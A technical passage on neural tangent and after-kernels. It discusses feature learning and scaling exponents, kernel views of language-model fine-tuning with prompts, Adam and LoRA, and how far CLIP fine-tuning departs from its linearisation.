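Kernels from trained networks have the two lowest exponents in the earlier table, even though they are good kernels. Vyas and colleagues found that a kernel taken from a network trained on n images has nearly the same test error as the network when it is refitted on those images. The after-kernel therefore accounts for the network's accuracy at that size, but not for how accuracy improves with more data, because training the network on more images also produces a better kernel.

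The network trained on 16,000 images had an error of about 5.5%, so its after-kernel should have about the same error when refitted on those images. With an exponent of 0.103 and no offset, the same kernel would have an error of 7.8% when refitted on only 500 images, about half the 15.0% of a network trained on 500. The kernel has already learnt from 16,000 labelled images, so a small sample is enough to use it well. Its low exponent reflects an error that is already low at 500 images and falls slowly as more are added. With a million images, the kernel's error would be about 3.5%, while the network's would be about 1.5%.

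Vyas and colleagues also refitted after-kernels on 500 images while varying how many images the original network had seen. The test error kept falling as that number grew, up to 1,024,000 images, so no single after-kernel can substitute for the network at every training-set size.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, tested such kernels on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained small networks for up to 200 epochs, took the kernel at several points during training, and fitted a support vector machine with each one. This classifier separates the training examples by the widest possible margin in the kernel's feature space. It does not start from the network's predictions.

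The kernel improved greatly within a few epochs for fully connected networks on digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs. It had less room to improve for a convolutional network on digits, where the initial kernel was already good. For much of training, the kernel classifier had a lower test error than the network, which caught up later. In these cases, the network had useful features well before its output made full use of them.

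Long also trained networks at different learning rates until they reached the same low training loss. Higher rates generally produced better kernels. This fits the comparison by Fort and colleagues, in which a high learning rate kept its advantage long after the first few epochs.

A kernel formed from the activations of the last hidden layer alone can substitute for the after-kernel and takes less compute. In most of Long's tests it gave nearly the same accuracy, although on one pair of digits the full after-kernel was substantially better.

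### Why a changing kernel can improve the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, derive how feature learning changes a related exponent, the one for training time. Their model is a two-layer linear network that receives fresh examples at every step, so the result does not directly explain the exponents of Vyas and colleagues, who trained repeatedly on fixed datasets of different sizes.

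Suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue of the infinite-width NTK is proportional to k^(−a), and the part of the target outside the first k eigenfunctions is proportional to k^(−ab). A small b means that much of the target lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, so the task is hard for this kernel. By time t, a frozen kernel has learnt the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are roughly the first t^(1/a), so the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−b).

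If b is below 1, fitting the target exactly would require infinitely large weights. The weights keep growing as training continues, and when features can change, the kernel grows with them. Let the loss fall as t^(−r). Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−r), so by time t the network has made as much progress as the frozen kernel would in a time proportional to t^(2−r). The loss must therefore fall as t^(−b(2−r)). Both expressions describe the same loss, which gives

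r = b(2 − r), or r = 2b/(1 + b).

This is larger than b, and nearly twice as large when b is small. If b is above 1, the weights converge and the kernel stops growing. Feature learning can then lower the loss but does not change the exponent. Feature learning does not change how the final loss depends on the number of weights in either case.

In this model, the loss under a slowly changing kernel follows the frozen kernel's power law until a time of about γ^(−1/(1−r)), where γ sets the speed of feature learning. For b = 0.3, halving γ makes this period about 3.6 times as long. On a hard task, a smaller γ can delay the departure from the frozen kernel but not prevent it.

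Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks. For a large synthetic version of MNIST, b was 0.30 and the predicted exponent of 0.46 matched the network well. Halving the loss at that exponent takes about 4.5 times as many steps, compared with 10 times for a frozen kernel. For CIFAR-5m, b was only 0.075. The loss followed the predicted exponent of 0.14 at first, then fell faster. The model's learnt features are always combinations of its initial ones, which may not be true of real networks.

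### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains a network on a new task starting from pretrained weights θ₀, so the initial kernel already contains features from pre-training. The theorems on wide, randomly initialised networks do not apply here. But the early gap between the network and its linearisation still depends on the square of the initial errors, so a model that is already nearly right on the new task should stay close to its linearisation for longer.

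*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. It used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each test on five random samples of the data. The table compares the test accuracy from fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent to that from fitting the initial kernel, with 64 examples per class.

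| Task | Fine-tuned | Initial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Equal accuracy does not show that the model followed its kernel, so Malladi and colleagues added two checks. First, they inserted the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model and required it to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Second, they compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning and required its entries to change by less than 200% on average. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests.

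These thresholds are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say that they chose them by hand. A kernel whose entries had all tripled would only just fail the second check. "Kernel behaviour" in this sense is a much looser standard than agreement to within 10%, the tolerance suggested earlier for the output gap.

### The role of the prompt

These results depend on how the task is presented. The usual method adds a new output layer to the pretrained model. Malladi and colleagues instead added a prompt that turned each task into filling in a blank. For example, a film review is followed by "It was" and a missing word, and the model classifies the review by comparing its scores for "great" and "terrible". Removing the prompt widened the kernel's gap behind fine-tuning from 3 percentage points to as much as 16 on some tasks.

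Their theorem explains why a prompt could help. It assumes that the pretrained model's loss derivatives on the new task shrink to zero as the width grows, so an infinitely wide model would already solve the task. Fine-tuning then has to change very little, and the kernel stays fixed. A randomly initialised output layer cannot satisfy this assumption, because its first predictions are poor at any width.

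The tasks on which the kernel failed often had awkward prompts. The prompt for question types was just a colon, and those for sentence pairs could produce ungrammatical text. But this explanation for the failures came after the results, and QNLI and RTE do not fit it well. The pretrained model did little better than chance on both, yet the kernel could still solve them, so the pretrained model's initial accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

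### A kernel for Adam

Language models usually train with Adam, for which the plain tangent kernel is the wrong one. Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly like an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component. For one training example x′ with loss derivative ℓ′, each weight moves by η in the direction that reduces the loss, so the output at x changes by about

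−η · sign(ℓ′) · ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

The last product replaces the ordinary kernel, and it is not symmetric. If the gradients at x and x′ are (3, 0.1) and (1, −1), training on x′ affects x with strength 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, while training on x affects x′ with strength 1 − 1 = 0. The formula also no longer includes the size of the error, so the steps do not shrink as the error shrinks.

Malladi and colleagues prove that this kernel describes sign-based training if the gradients stay nearly constant. They also tried a symmetric version, which takes the sign of both gradients, and it gave similar accuracy on most tasks. But when classifying question types with 16 examples per class, the asymmetric kernel reached 23% accuracy and the symmetric one 58%. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the non-standard method needed to fit an asymmetric kernel caused this gap. The approximation covers only the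 start of training with Adam, since later updates depend on the whole history of gradients.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained in fine-tuning by freezing each pretrained weight matrix W and training a small correction BA. B has k columns and A has k rows, with k much smaller than the dimensions of W. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the initial gradient with respect to A is Bᵀ times the gradient with respect to W. This is a random projection, which approximately preserves inner products when k is large enough. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. In their experiments, both methods reached similar accuracy on several tasks.

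The theorem explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning follows its kernel. Even if the output were exactly linear in W, LoRA's own kernel would change during training, because the output would contain the product BA, which has the same form as the earlier example f = uv. By analogy, a larger starting scale for B should keep the kernel constant for longer.

### CLIP leaves its linearisation

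Image models give a less favourable result. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on eight image classification tasks. When they put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, it was much less accurate than the fine-tuned network at every size. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights out of the region where the first-order expansion is accurate.

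They also trained the linearised model directly, and its accuracy was then usually close to the fine-tuned network's. Their published averages imply roughly these accuracies on a single task:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned network | Its weights in the linearised model | Linearised model trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (ViT-B/32) | 48% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| Largest (ViT-L/14) | 64% | 96% | 84% | 95% |

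The last two columns show that the pretrained kernel is good enough to solve these tasks, but that the network does not solve them by following it. The linearised model is therefore suitable for someone who needs only an accurate kernel model, but not for predicting how the network changes during training.

The disagreement with the language-model results is smaller than it looks. In the table, the linearised model with the fine-tuned weights recovers about half of the improvement for the smallest CLIP model and about 60% for the largest. Malladi and colleagues would count a recovery of 50% as a pass. They also used very few training examples, which a model can probably fit with smaller changes to its weights.

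Pre-training makes the kernel good. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started the smallest model from random weights, the network reached 48.5% and the linearised model only 27.8%.

Linearised fine-tuning can even work better than ordinary fine-tuning when one model has to handle several tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each of eight tasks, then added all the weight changes to the pretrained weights. For the smallest model they tested, the combined model's average accuracy across the tasks was 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5% with linearised fine-tuning.

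### Keeping fine-tuning close to its kernel

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained weights, one can enforce it with the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² described earlier. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, analyse this for square loss. Let E again be the initial error and Lip(f) the greatest rate at which the outputs change with the weights. For a constant penalty, they prove that the weights move at most

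2 · Lip(f) · E · (1 − e^(−βt))/β.

With the penalty, the distance never exceeds 2·Lip(f)·E/β, whereas the corresponding bound without it grows in proportion to t.

Their bound on the gap between the outputs is weaker. It is

2 · Lip(f)² · E · (1 + 4 · Lip(∇f) · E/β) · (t − (1 − e^(−βt))/β),

where Lip(∇f) is the same rate for the gradients. For large t this grows in proportion to t, so it eventually stops guaranteeing anything useful. It also stays positive when Lip(∇f) is zero, although a network whose gradients never change is identical to its linearisation. The all-time bound in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* is stronger, but it requires a very wide network and starts from random weights.

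A large β can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest setting β in proportion to the pretrained model's initial error.

They also tested LoRA on large language models and report a strong correlation between the kernel's eigenvalues and performance after fine-tuning when the linearisation is a good approximation. They propose computing the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue before training, to compare choices such as which layers to adapt. The kernel can be used to choose the better of two configurations even if neither model follows it closely to the end of fine-tuning.
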